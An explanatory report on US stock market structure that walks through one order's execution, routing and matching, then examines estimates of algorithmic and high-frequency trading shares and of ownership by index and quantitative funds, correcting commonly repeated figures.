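# Algorithmic trading's share of US markets and human oversight of AI-run funds

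## How a US stock trade is decided, sent and matched

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least the timing, price, size or routing of orders. These programs carry out most trading in US shares, including for investors who pick every share themselves. Some funds also use computers to choose their shares. An index fund buys whatever a published list contains, a quantitative fund follows statistical models in the hope of beating the market, and in an AI-run fund machine-learning models make or propose most investment decisions. The room for human judgement depends on which parts of a trade the computer handles, and these parts are easiest to tell apart by following one order.

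### The decision and the order book

Suppose that a pension fund wants to buy 500,000 shares of a company at about $50 each, or about $25 million in total. (The fund and the company are imaginary, but the market statistics alongside them are real.) The fund's portfolio manager has read the company's accounts, compared it with its rivals and concluded that the market undervalues it. A colleague checks that the new holding would stay within the fund's limits, for instance on exposure to one industry. People have now made the investment decision, and the manager passes the order to the fund's trading desk. The order contains little more than the company's name, the word "buy", a quantity and perhaps a highest acceptable price.

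The trader at the desk could send the whole order to an exchange at once, but that would be expensive. For each share an exchange keeps an order book, a running list of the prices at which traders currently offer to buy or sell, and how much. At some moment the book for this company might look like this:

| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $50.04 | | 2,200 |
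| $50.03 | | 1,500 |
| $50.02 | | 900 |
| $50.01 | | 400 |
| $49.98 | 500 | |
| $49.97 | 1,100 | |

The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, here $49.98, and the lowest price any seller accepts is the ask, here $50.01. The gap between them is the spread. Three cents on a $50 share is 6 basis points, or hundredths of a percent, which is about normal for a large company. Virtu, a large market maker and broker, reported in its *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026) that the median spread for shares in the S&P 500 index was 6.4 basis points in April 2026, excluding the first and last half hour of the trading day. Virtu's figure a month earlier was 7.7. The median for the smaller companies in the Russell 2000 index was 21.4 basis points in April, so a trader would usually lose much more to the spread on the same trade in one of them.

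The exchange's computer, called the matching engine, pairs an incoming order with the best-priced order in the book first. When several orders have the same price, the earliest usually trades first. A buyer who takes only the first 400 shares pays 1.5 cents per share more than the midpoint between bid and ask. A buyer who takes all 5,000 shares on offer pays an average of $50.031, or 3.6 cents above the midpoint, and leaves no shares for sale up to $50.04. The pension fund wants a hundred times that many shares. Sellers would also notice such a large buyer and raise their prices. Liquidity is how easily a large amount can trade without moving the price, and the trader's job is to find enough of it over hours or days.

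### Execution

The usual tool is an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order, already decided on, into small ones to reduce its effect on the price. Brokers offer a range of them. One common kind aims for the day's volume-weighted average price, VWAP = Σ(price × shares) ÷ Σ(shares), summed over all the day's trades. It spreads the order across the day in line with the usual pattern of trading. Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026), a brokerage's monthly count, reports that 8.04% of all volume in August 2026 traded at the close, when exchanges hold an auction to set the day's final price. A program following that pattern would leave about 40,000 of the 500,000 shares for the end of the day.

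Another kind trades a fixed fraction of the market's volume in the stock. At 10%, a 500,000-share order finishes once 5 million shares have traded, which takes about half a day if the stock trades 10 million shares a day. A third kind balances the risks of buying too fast and too slowly. Fast buying pushes the price up, while slow buying leaves more time for the price to rise for other reasons before the order is complete. Traders often judge the result by the implementation shortfall, the difference between the price when the manager decided to buy and the average price the fund paid. If the price was $50.00 at the decision and the fund paid an average of $50.04, the shortfall is 4 cents a share, or $20,000 on the whole order.

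Orders are split into very small trades. On POSIT, an off-exchange venue that Virtu runs, the average trade in the main session was 233 shares in May 2026, according to Virtu's *POSIT ATS Monthly Execution Metrics* (2026). Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025) gives a similar average, 210 shares, for the short auctions that Cboe, an exchange operator, runs during the day. At 233 shares per trade, the pension fund's order becomes more than 2,100 trades. Some venues still handle large trades, known as blocks. The average in POSIT's block session was 7,083 shares, which would reduce the number of trades to about 70. But Rosenblatt put blocks traded during the day at only 5.7% of volume in August.

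The trader chose the algorithm, the start and end times and the price limit, and can pause the order if news breaks. No person chooses the time or size of any of the 2,100 individual trades.

### Routing

A second program, the router, then chooses where to send each small order. SIFMA's *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), from the trade association of the US securities industry, counts 17 exchanges, more than 30 alternative trading systems and over 200 other off-exchange venues. Three companies own most of the big exchanges. In February 2026, the exchanges owned by the New York Stock Exchange's parent company handled 20.0% of all shares traded, Nasdaq's handled 15.3% and Cboe's handled 9.8%. Independent exchanges handled 7.0%, and the remaining 47.8% traded off-exchange.

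Off-exchange trading comes in two main forms. An alternative trading system matches its customers' orders with one another, often without showing them beforehand, and traders call the systems that hide orders dark pools. A dealer takes the other side of a customer's order and trades with its own money. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) attributes 81.3% of off-exchange volume to dealers and 18.7% to alternative trading systems, which therefore handle less than a tenth of the whole market's volume. "Dark" and "off-exchange" overlap but are not synonyms, partly because exchanges also hold hidden orders, which made up 17.2% of the volume on Cboe's own exchanges in 2025.

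For a piece of 300 shares, the router might first try a dark pool at the midpoint, $49.995. If a seller is waiting there, the fund saves 1.5 cents a share compared with paying the ask. That is $4.50 on this piece and would be $7,500 if the full order could trade that way. By Rosenblatt's count, about a quarter of off-exchange volume in August 2026 traded at the midpoint. If no seller is waiting, the router can post a bid of $49.98 on an exchange and wait. If the bid is still unfilled when the algorithm has fallen behind schedule, the router cancels it and buys at the ask, $50.01.

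Regulation narrows the choice. According to Cboe, Rule 611 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, bars an exchange from executing an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. If another exchange offers the stock at $50.00, the fund's buy order cannot trade at $50.01 until that offer is gone. The rule is under review, and the SEC held two roundtables on it in late 2025.

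### Market making

The 400 shares on offer at $50.01 most likely belong to a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. Its program sells the pension fund 300 shares. If the firm can buy 300 back at $49.98 before prices move, it earns $9.

The market maker may not get the chance, because the 300 shares are a small part of a much larger purchase, and the rest will probably push the price up. If the market maker has to pay $50.05 a share to buy the 300 shares back, it loses $12. Traders call this danger adverse selection. The people most eager to trade are often those whose trading or information is about to move the price. The market maker protects itself by constantly revising its prices. Its program raises both its bid and its ask after several purchases in a row, or when the price of a related share or an index future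 rises. If a market maker is slow, faster traders can profit by trading at its outdated prices, which is one reason many of the largest market makers practise high-frequency trading (HFT), very fast algorithmic trading with many orders and short holding periods.

Constant revision of orders produces far more messages than trades. *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reported at the end of November that the New York Stock Exchange had handled more than a trillion messages on each of three days. These messages include new orders, changes and cancellations, and the company runs options exchanges as well as stock exchanges. By comparison, the whole US stock market trades about 20 billion shares a day.

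After the matching engine pairs the two orders, the venue reports the trade to the public data feed, and cash and shares change hands one business day later. Nobody at the pension fund, the broker or the market maker approves the individual match.

### Three layers, automated separately

The trade in this example has three layers that a firm can automate independently: the investment decision, its execution, and market making. The pension fund automated only execution, and the market maker on the other side automated market making. The purchase still counts as algorithmic trading under the usual definition because programs decided its timing, size and routing, even though a person chose the share after reading the accounts.

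A rule can also choose the stock while people carry out the trade. An index fund may need the same 500,000 shares because the company has joined its index, even if nobody at the fund has an opinion about the company. The fund's trader may then phone a dealer and negotiate one price for the whole block. A figure for "computer trading" can include the first purchase and leave out the second, or do the opposite, depending on which layer it measures.

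Machine learning can be used at any layer. With fixed rules, a programmer writes down what the computer should do, such as take 10% of the volume or buy shares that cost less than twelve times annual earnings. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies past examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit what happened. An execution desk might train a model to predict the next ten minutes' volume, a market maker to predict the next small price move, and a fund to predict next month's returns from hundreds of signals. A model can pick up combinations of weak signals that nobody would have thought to write down, but it may also fit coincidences in past data, and its users may struggle to explain an order. Trading agents, today usually built on large language models, can research, decide and place trades in sequence, so a single system may cover both the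 decision and its execution.

### Who trades

The pension fund in the example is a stock picker. Stock pickers may use models for research, but a person makes the final choice, and they typically hold a share for months or years. Quantitative funds vary more widely, with some holding shares for months and others trading many times a day. Their staff mostly design and supervise the models instead of judging individual companies.

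Index funds trade little in normal times and a great deal when their index changes. The Russell indexes, which many US funds track, revised their membership in late June 2026, and a record $553.9 billion traded at the close (Traders Magazine, *June Russell Reconstitution Concludes with Record $553.9 Billion Traded at the Close*, 2026). That closing auction alone equaled more than two-fifths of the entire market's average daily trading that month. Index funds did not account for the whole sum, because other traders also take part, some of them to profit from the funds' predictable purchases.

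Retail investors, people trading for themselves, made up 21% of volume in 2025, up from about 10% historically, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that SIFMA cites. They choose their own shares, usually on a phone, and programs handle the rest of the trade. Most of their orders never reach an exchange, because brokers commonly send them to a wholesaler, a market maker that fills retail orders from its own account. Wholesalers want these orders because a person buying 20 shares is seldom starting a 500,000-share purchase. Since they face less adverse selection, they can sell at slightly under $50.01 and still profit. MEMX's *Year in Review* (2026), from another exchange operator, puts the wholesalers' share of all US volume at 32% in 2025, up from 28% a year earlier.

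### The size of the market

An average of 17.6 billion shares worth $1.1 trillion changed hands each day in 2025, according to Cboe. Both figures were more than 40% higher than in 2024. Off-exchange trading made up 50.6% of share volume, exceeding half for the first time in a full year. These totals include exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade like a company's. ETFs made up 28.7% of the shares traded in February 2026, according to SIFMA.

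Daily volume over the first eight months of 2026 was 9.6% above the 2025 average, but it varied widely. June set a record of 23.38 billion shares and $1.29 trillion a day, which Rosenblatt attributes to the Russell changes, a large expiry of options and futures, and a surge in shares priced below a dollar. By August the averages had fallen to 16.38 billion shares and $933.5 billion. The off-exchange share fell to 46.6% in March, which Virtu says was its lowest since June 2024, and was back at 50.1% in July, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026).

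Counting shares gives low-priced stocks a lot of weight. Shares priced below a dollar made up 15% of volume in 2025, by MEMX's figures, but far less of the value traded. They also trade heavily off-exchange, which helps explain why off-exchange venues had 47.8% of the shares traded in February 2026 but only 42.7% of the value. Neither measure shows how much of the trading is automated. The off-exchange total, for example, includes both blocks that people negotiate by phone and retail orders that a wholesaler's program fills in milliseconds.

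## How much US trading volume is automated

Neither the SEC nor the exchanges publish a figure for the share of US stock trading that computers carry out. Brokers, academics and journalists have offered estimates since about 2009, most of them for high-frequency trading (HFT) alone. The usual estimate today is that HFT makes up about half of US stock trading, but the evidence for it is old and limited. Institutional investors report sending nearly 40% of their orders through execution algorithms. In futures, where each order is tagged as manual or automated, computers accounted for about 70% of the volume at the largest US exchange group between late 2016 and late 2018. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they can't be meaningfully added or ranked.

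### One trade, two sides

Much of the disagreement over HFT comes down to arithmetic. Every trade has a buyer and a seller. An analyst can count the trades in which HFT firms take part, or count only the buying and selling that those firms do themselves. Take 100 trades of equal size:

| Who trades with whom | Trades | Purchases and sales by HFT firms | Purchases and sales by others |
|---|---|---|---|
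| HFT firm with HFT firm | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| HFT firm with another trader | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Two other traders | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 130 |

HFT firms make 70 of the 200 purchases and sales in the 100 trades, which is 35%. A headline could instead put them at 60% of the market, because they take part in 60 of the trades. Counting participation inflates every group's share. The other traders take part in 90 trades, so the two groups' percentages add up to 150%.

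If HFT firms take part in a fraction P of all trading and are on both sides of a fraction B of it, their share of all buying and selling is (P + B) ÷ 2. Here that is (60% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 35%. If HFT firms take part in 70% of trading, their share of buying and selling could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 70%, depending on how often they trade with each other. A pension fund might care more about how often it trades with an HFT firm. In the example, the other traders make 130 purchases and sales, of which 50, or 38%, are with an HFT firm.

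### Labelling firms

An exchange knows which firm sent each order, so it can sort its members into high-frequency trading (HFT) firms and others and add up each group's trades. Nasdaq did this for academic researchers, and *High Frequency Trading and Its Impact on Market Quality* (Brogaard, 2010) used the resulting records for 120 companies' shares in 2008, 2009 and one week of February 2010. Nasdaq labelled 26 firms as HFT based on their websites and what it knew of their trading. These firms had no customers and traded their own money. They tended to switch several times a day between betting that a share would rise and betting that it would fall, and they placed many short-lived orders for each trade they made.

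The records also show which kind of firm placed the order waiting in the book and which kind sent the incoming order that traded against it. Both ways of counting are therefore possible. The last column below is the average of the two columns before it:

| Measured by | HFT firm on at least one side | HFT firm sent the incoming order | HFT firm placed the waiting order | HFT share of all buying and selling |
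|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar value | 68.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 42.0% |
| Number of trades | 73.8% | 43.6% | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Number of shares | 71.6% | 38.4% | 47.3% | 42.9% |

The 68.5% in Brogaard's abstract is the share of dollar volume in which an HFT firm was on at least one side of the trade. HFT firms were on both sides of 15.4% of dollar volume, and they accounted for 42% of all buying and selling. Other traders were on at least one side of nearly 85%. *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (Hirschey, 2013) puts HFT firms at 40% of Nasdaq volume in 2009, which is close to the 42% figure. Both figures come from Nasdaq, so their agreement is little evidence about trading elsewhere.

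Nasdaq's list missed much fast trading because it excluded the trading desks of large banks, brokers that give customers direct access to the market, small HFT firms, and independent firms that sent their orders under another member's identifier. Those exclusions make 42% too low. But the sample also favored large companies, which raises the figure because HFT firms trade more in them. The companies in the sample had an average market value of $17.6 billion, against $3.37 billion for listed companies in a standard database. Among the 120 companies sampled, HFT firms' share of buying and selling was about 42% for the 40 largest and 18% for the 40 smallest. The data also omit the opening and closing auctions and all trading outside Nasdaq.

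Labelling a firm as HFT also counts everything it does as HFT, including any position it keeps for days. The estimate also depends on which businesses get the label. The hardest case today is the wholesalers, which handle about a third of US volume. They are highly automated, and some belong to companies that also practise HFT on exchanges, but they trade directly with brokers' customers, which HFT firms in the usual sense do not. Including or excluding them could easily change an estimate for the whole market by more than ten percentage points.

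### Inferring HFT from orders

Researchers who cannot see firms' names look for signs of automated trading in public market data, such as bursts of cancellations, many orders per trade, small trades and very fast reactions. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) studied Nasdaq orders timed to the millisecond and found activity recurring at regular intervals, which they attributed to agency algorithms, the programs that execute orders for clients. They treated very fast responses to market events as the hallmark of HFT firms trading for themselves.

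Ordinary execution algorithms, like the pension fund's in the earlier example, leave many of the same traces as high-frequency trading (HFT). The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) quotes SEC staff on this problem. Without data that tie orders to accounts, the staff wrote in 2014, measures based on messages and trade sizes pick up a great deal of computer-assisted trading that is not HFT. Such measures can also miss an HFT firm that sends a single order to take an outdated price.

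According to the SEC's *Research and Analysis*, a list of its staff's work on market structure, the ratio of traded volume to ordered volume is more than ten times higher for company shares than for exchange-traded products such as ETFs. A rule that treats many orders per trade as a sign of HFT would therefore flag ETF trading far more often than share trading, even if the same firms did both. The exchanges' data feeds also report changes to orders differently, so SEC staff had to adjust their measures to compare exchanges.

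Estimates of high-frequency trading (HFT) vary widely with the method used. In 2014, the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, applied two methods to the same shares. HFT made up 24% of the value traded when the regulator classified firms by their main business, and 43% when it classified them by how quickly they changed or cancelled orders.

### Asking traders

Surveys cover a different part of the market, the funds and other institutions that hire brokers to execute their orders. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), a research firm, reported in January that these investors do nearly 40% of their US share trading through algorithms. The full study, *U.S. equity market trends 2025*, draws on interviews with 253 traders at North American investing institutions between January and June 2025. It also found that 36% of trading desks use an "algo wheel", a system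 that allocates orders among brokers' algorithms by rule, up from a little over 30% a year earlier.

The figure of nearly 40% is a share of institutional orders, so it leaves out HFT firms and people trading for themselves. The survey also counts an order as "high-touch" rather than algorithmic if the institution asks a person at a broker to handle it, even if that person then feeds it into an algorithm. Trades of whole portfolios and orders sent to crossing networks, which match buyers with sellers directly, have their own categories, although computers do much of the work there too. The figure is therefore better read as the share of institutional trading that investors knowingly hand to an algorithm. The share in which a program chooses the time and size of each trade is probably larger.

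The three most popular kinds of trading algorithm in 2020 were those that minimise implementation shortfall, follow the volume-weighted average price, or trade only in dark pools, according to Coalition Greenwich (2021). The first kind handled 20% of algorithmic volume, up from 18% a year earlier. Surveys of algorithm use, however complete, don't measure how many investment decisions come from a model.

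### Tags on futures orders

Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, have the best data. Orders at CME Group, the Chicago company that runs the largest US futures exchanges, carry a tag showing whether a person or an automated system entered them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, can see both the tags and the trades. Two of its economists, Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, compared the automated share of CME volume in two successive two-year periods:

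| Type of future | Nov 2014 to Oct 2016 | Nov 2016 to Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Weighted by volume, these come to about 70% of all trading in the second period, up from about 65% in the first. People entered 26% by hand, and the remaining 4% or so traded in pits or as privately arranged blocks. A second CFTC staff study, of 30 contracts from 2013 to 2018, found that the percentage of automated orders rose in all futures markets, according to the National Law Review's summary, *CFTC Staff Issues Research Report on Impact of Automated Orders* (2019).

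Not every contract within those broad groups became more automated. Trading in the E-mini NASDAQ 100, a future on an index of large technology and other companies, became more manual even as its volume grew from 134 million to 176 million contracts. The automated share also varied by type of trade. In S&P 500 futures, computers did 77% of ordinary trading but only 32% of spread trading, in which a trader buys one contract and sells a related one at the same time. Much spread trading happens when contracts near expiry and traders move their positions into later ones. The automated share dips in those weeks, so a study of a single month could be misleading.

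Because both sides of a trade carry a tag, Haynes and Roberts could also separate trades between two automated systems from trades between a system and a person. This avoids the confusion over participation that affects the HFT figures. The tag does not record speed or purpose, so a program that buys for a pension fund all afternoon gets the same tag as one that trades thousands of times an hour. Haynes and Roberts found that, in many contracts, large automated traders closed out much of what they bought or sold within a day and often within a minute, while manual traders held their positions far longer. Much of the automated volume therefore looked like HFT, but the tag cannot show how much.

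The figure for share-index futures, nearly 74%, includes every automated order, while the figure for shares, about half, includes only HFT, so the two don't show that futures are more automated. If share orders were tagged the same way as futures orders, the execution algorithms of funds and brokers would count too, and the gap might disappear.

Investors trade Treasuries, the US government's bonds, both directly, in the cash market, and through futures. The tag covers only the futures. Automated systems accounted for about 67% of trading in 10-year Treasury futures by the mid-2010s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016), and for 71.2% of trading in all interest-rate futures by 2016–18. There is no comparable percentage for the cash market. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* (2020) pointed out that after CME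 bought the trading company Nex Group in 2018, CME could see most trading in both cash Treasuries and Treasury futures, while no regulator could.

### From the 2009 peak to "just over half"

The history of the HFT figures begins with guesses. In January 2010 the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a long request for public comment, described HFT as trading by professionals who use their own money and trade a great many times a day. It added five traits that people often attributed to such firms:

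- very fast programs for generating, routing and executing orders;
- computers placed next to an exchange's own, and direct data feeds;
- very short holding periods;
- many orders cancelled soon after the firm sends them;
- few or no unhedged positions left at the end of the day.

The SEC chose not to turn this list into a definition. It noted that one firm may run several strategies at once, only some of which generate large numbers of trades. Estimates of HFT volume varied widely but were typically 50% of the total or higher. The SEC had not measured this itself, and its footnote cites two news articles. Reuters put HFT at 60% of US share volume in December 2009, and the Wall Street Journal put it at more than half in August 2009. It is unclear from the sentences the SEC quotes whether these figures count participation or HFT firms' own buying and selling.

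Later that year Brogaard's paper provided much better evidence, but only for one exchange. Its figure for the whole market, 77% of dollar volume, was an extrapolation and again measured participation. By then the boom was nearly over. Rosenblatt estimated that HFT firms carried out up to two-thirds of US share trades between 2008 and 2011 and about half afterwards. The number of shares they traded fell more steeply, from about 3.25 billion a day in 2009 to 1.6 billion in 2012, because the whole market was trading less. Their average profit per share fell from about a tenth of a cent to a twentieth.

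The consultancy TABB Group estimated that US revenue from high-frequency trading (HFT) fell from about $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.3 billion in 2014. The Congressional Research Service, which collected these estimates in 2014, listed several explanations for the decline: new firms had entered the market, other investors had caught up technologically, and exchanges had raised the price of fast connections. Its next study, in 2016, put HFT at roughly 55% of US share volume. The estimates are too imprecise for a move from "about half" to 55% to be evidence of a recovery.

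The SEC returned to the subject in August 2020 with its *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets*, which Congress had ordered in a 2018 law on financial regulation. The report was a one-off, and the SEC's list of its market-structure research, last updated in February 2025, contains no regular estimate of HFT or algorithmic trading. The statistics on the list cover how long quotes last, how often they lead to a trade, and how much volume executes against hidden orders.

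Only press figures are available for the present. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts HFT at "just over half" of US share volume and at 24% to 43% in Europe, without giving a year or source. The European figures are the two results that the EU regulator published in 2014, based on trading data from May 2013. The US figure may well be equally old, since it matches what the Congressional Research Service reported in 2014 and 2016. It is a reasonable summary of the mid-2010s but weak evidence about 2025 or 2026.

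Retail trading has grown since 2014, bringing wholesalers more business. An analyst who counts wholesalers as HFT firms would therefore probably find a higher HFT share now than in 2014, but one who counts only proprietary trading on exchanges might find a lower share.

### Where 60 to 75% and 80% come from

Many web pages still put algorithmic or high-frequency trading at 60 to 75% of the US stock market, a range that matches estimates from around the peak. Reuters gave 60% in 2009, Brogaard's data produced participation rates between 68.5% and 73.8%, and The Brattle Group's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2011) put HFT firms at over 70% of exchange volume, up from less than 10% at the start of the decade. The range fairly describes how often HFT firms took part in trades in those years, but it is not accurate for HFT today. If the Nasdaq data are a guide, it overstated the firms' own share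 of buying and selling even at the peak.

Later sources have repeated the numbers without their dates. A web page titled *Algorithmic and High Frequency Trading*, for example, gives 60 to 73% as current data from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The page is not a reliable source for the percentage, because it also refers to an SEC report of April 2026 and names Gary Gensler as the SEC's chairman, although he left the post in January 2025.

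The origin of the 80% figure is less obvious, but one likely source is the first CFTC staff study of futures, which covered October 2012 to October 2014. In the main text of its 2016 report, the Congressional Research Service says that automated systems were on at least one side of nearly 80% of foreign exchange futures volume, but in the summary it gives the same number as the share of *high-frequency* trading (HFT). Anyone who read only the summary would have mistaken a figure for all automated orders for one about HFT, and could then have carelessly dropped the words "foreign exchange futures". Later CFTC data, which show 84.4% for those contracts, support the original figure, but it has no support as a measure of HFT in US shares.

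For algorithmic trading in the broad sense, 80% of US share volume might still be about right, though nobody has measured it. Brogaard knew of no estimate in 2010. One rough calculation assumes that HFT firms do half of all buying and selling, retail investors 21%, as in 2025, and institutions the remaining 29%, with institutions sending 40% of their orders through algorithms. Programs would then choose the time, price or size for about 62% of all buying and selling. Reaching 80% would require also counting retail orders, which programs route and fill. The total would then be 83%.

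But if "half" refers to participation and HFT firms do only 30% of the buying and selling, the two totals fall to about 50% and 71%. These totals are only an illustration, because they combine numbers from different years and methods, but they show that the definition matters at least as much as the data. An estimate of how much trading happens without a person choosing the moment could be near 50%, while an estimate of how much involves any automated step could be above 80%.

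### Why no official series exists

An official series would need a definition of HFT, and the US has no legal one. A working group of the CFTC's technology advisory committee drafted a definition that combined automated decisions, fast connections and high message rates, but it was never binding. A 2013–14 congressional bill, H.R. 2292, would have required the CFTC to write a definition for futures and other derivatives. Opponents argued that any usable definition needs arbitrary thresholds, and that measuring firms against them would require an enormous amount of data. The objection to thresholds has some merit, because a firm just below a threshold of, say, a thousand messages a day trades much like one just above it, and firms could change their behaviour to stay below the line.

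The CFTC came closest to creating an official category. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have designated certain trading firms as "AT Persons" and required risk controls at those firms, their brokers and the exchanges. The CFTC could have used a list of designated firms to compile statistics on futures trading. The proposal drew 54 comment letters from exchanges, trade associations and others, and the agency withdrew it in July 2020 (CFTC, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). CFTC staff could still calculate the automated share from order tags, as Haynes and Roberts did in a series that ends in October 2018.

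The public record of share trades gives the price, size and time but not the buyer or seller. Regulators can see more through the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database built to follow every order in US shares and options from the customer's account to its execution. In principle, the SEC could use it to sort accounts by behaviour and publish each type's percentage of trading every month. It has not done so, and the database may not survive. An appeals court has overturned the order that set out its funding, and WatersTechnology reported that lawyers thought the ruling could end the database ahead of a full review that the SEC had promised.

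## How much trading and ownership belong to computer-driven funds

Analysts estimate how much money follows rules or models by sorting investors by type and adding up what each type owns or trades. Order data would not be enough, because even a database that tied every order to an account would not show how the account's owner chose the shares. A pension fund whose manager reads financial statements may use the same broker's algorithm as a fund whose model ranks 3,000 companies overnight.

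Many of the numbers in circulation come from two estimates. Marko Kolanovic, then JPMorgan's global head of quantitative and derivatives research, published one in June 2017, and The Economist published the other in October 2019. Writers who repeat these estimates often confuse owning shares with trading them.

### Owning and trading

A fund's share of trading depends on how much it owns and on its turnover, the rate at which it replaces its holdings. The US market as a whole turns over roughly four times a year. Trading averaged $1.1 trillion a day in 2025, according to Cboe, or about $275 trillion over 250 trading days. The shares were worth about $71 trillion at the end of the year. The $71 trillion is estimated from ICI's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026), the US fund industry's statistical yearbook, which reports that funds investing mainly in US companies held $21.4 trillion,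 about 30% of the market.

Individual funds can be very far from this average. The two in this table are imaginary, but the market totals are the real ones:

| | Index fund | Quantitative fund |
|---|---|---|
| Shares owned | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Holdings replaced in a year | 4% | 50 times over |
| Purchases plus sales in a year | $40 billion | $1 trillion |
| Share of the market's value | 0.7% | 0.014% |
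| Share of all buying and selling | 0.007% | 0.18% |

The index fund owns 50 times as much as the quantitative fund but trades one twenty-fifth as much. If every US index fund replaced 4% of its holdings a year, index funds would do about 0.2% of the trading, not counting purchases made with new money, while owning 19% of the market.

ETFs make this harder to see because their own shares trade heavily. Most of that trading is between investors and market makers and doesn't require the fund to buy or sell anything.

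Assets are also a poor guide to the size of a quantitative fund's positions, because many such funds use leverage to hold positions larger than their capital. A fund with $10 billion of investors' money might hold $40 billion of positions, including bets that some shares will fall. Statistics on hedge funds, the lightly regulated funds that most often use leverage this way, usually include only investors' money.

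### Kolanovic's 10% and 60%

In a note to JPMorgan's clients, Kolanovic estimated that passive and quantitative investors held about 60% of equity *assets*, up from less than 30% a decade earlier. He put the share of trading *volume* from "fundamental discretionary traders" at only about 10%. The financial blog Zerohedge quoted both estimates.

These traders are people who buy or sell a share because of what they think the company is worth. The other 90% includes HFT firms, market makers and quantitative funds, but presumably also people who trade on a tip, a price chart or a view about interest rates, so computers may not have decided all of it. It may also include some of the stock pickers' own trades, such as sales to pay out departing clients. Kolanovic gives neither his data nor his method in the passages that Zerohedge quotes, so it is unclear how he classified trades.

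The 60% looks too high as a share of the whole market. Four months later, BlackRock, one of the largest managers of index funds, estimated that index-tracking investors owned $11.9 trillion of the world's shares, or 17.5% (The Star, 2017). Active managers ran another 25.6%. The remaining 57% belonged to governments, pension funds, insurers and companies that held the shares without using an asset manager or tracking an index.

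Excluding that 57%, index trackers held 41% of the remainder, and adding quantitative funds would bring the total closer to 60%. Kolanovic's figure was therefore probably a share of professionally managed money. The comparison is rough because BlackRock's numbers are global. BlackRock also had a commercial interest in showing that index funds were not taking over the market.

Journalists soon confused the two estimates. Markets Media's *JPM* (2017), relaying a CNBC report, gave the 10% as a share of trading volume and then put passive and quantitative investing at "about 60 percent", omitting "of equity assets". The following February, Bershidsky's Bloomberg column *The Stock Market Is a Lot Like Bitcoin* (2018) gave the 60% as a share of trading.

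CNBC's *80% of the stock market is now on autopilot* (2019) gave a larger number. Citing JPMorgan, it put passive investments alone at 60% of equity assets and quantitative funds at another 20%. But Kolanovic's 60% had already included the quantitative funds, and by ICI's count, index funds' share of the US market rose only from 13% to 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2019. *Spotlight on role of automated trading amid Wall Street swoon* (Michel, December 2018) quoted a newer estimate from Kolanovic that about a third of stock market assets were actively managed. That leaves two-thirds for everything else, so CNBC probably counted the quantitative funds twice. CNBC's article also switched from assets to trading, and it may be another origin of the claim that computers do 80% of US stock trading.

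### The Economist's 35% and 60%

The Economist's *Masters of the universe* (2019), a leading article, covered funds run by computers that follow rules set by people. It gave them 35% of the US stock market and 60% of institutional equity assets, and The Economist also credited them with 60% of trading. The detail is in a longer companion article, The Economist's *March of the machines* (2019), which divided up the ownership of US companies like this:

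| Who runs the money | Share of US stock market value |
|---|---|
| Index portfolios of institutions | 14.7% |
| Index mutual funds | 7.7% |
| ETFs | 7.4% |
| Other computer-run funds, mainly quantitative | 5.3% |
| **All computer-run funds** | **35.1%** |
| **Funds run by people** | **24.3%** |
| **Other owners, including companies and governments** | **40.6%** |

Index products make up 85% of the computer-run total, and subtracting them leaves the 5.3% figure. That figure may be slightly low, because the article elsewhere puts quantitative funds at 10 to 15% of the $18 trillion to $19 trillion that funds managed, which would be 6 to 9% of a $31 trillion market.

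The 60% and 35% figures count the same money, but the 60% is a share of institutional assets only, which exclude the "other owners". Computer-run funds hold 35.1 ÷ (35.1 + 24.3), or 59%, of that smaller total.

The 60% figure for trading is harder to account for. The article's chart of trading by institutions shows that quantitative funds doubled their share from about 18% in 2010 to 36% in 2019, while traditional hedge funds fell from about 35% to 30%, asset managers from 30% to 20%, and banks from 18% to 12%. Even if every trade by an asset manager had followed a rule, quantitative funds and asset managers together would reach only 56%. The chart also leaves out individual investors and the middlemen who, according to the article, handle about half of all trading. The 60% must rest on other data or on a broader definition of rule-following.

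The article also cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that algorithms execute 80% of share trades and 90% of futures trades without human input. The estimate covers how trades are executed, so it includes orders from funds where people choose every share.

Later writers also misread the ownership figures. Toptal's *Human vs. Machine* states that quantitative funds own 35.1% of the market, which is four to seven times too high. Statista's *Computerized Trading* charts how much equity is run by computers and by humans, but describes the figures as shares of trading.

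Whether index funds count as computer-driven depends on the question. Nobody at the fund judges the companies it buys, but people at the index provider write the rules, and people decide to put their savings into the fund. The 5 to 9% figure is therefore the better one for concerns about machines making investment decisions, while the 35% is reasonable to use if the worry is that too few investors study companies.

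### Index funds today

Index funds held 19% of the value of US shares at the end of 2025, up from 11% ten years earlier, according to ICI, while the share held by actively managed funds fell from 18% to 11%. ICI also reports that index funds hold 52% of the assets in long-term funds, up from 19% in 2010. The 52% counts only money in mutual funds and ETFs, including those that own bonds and foreign shares.

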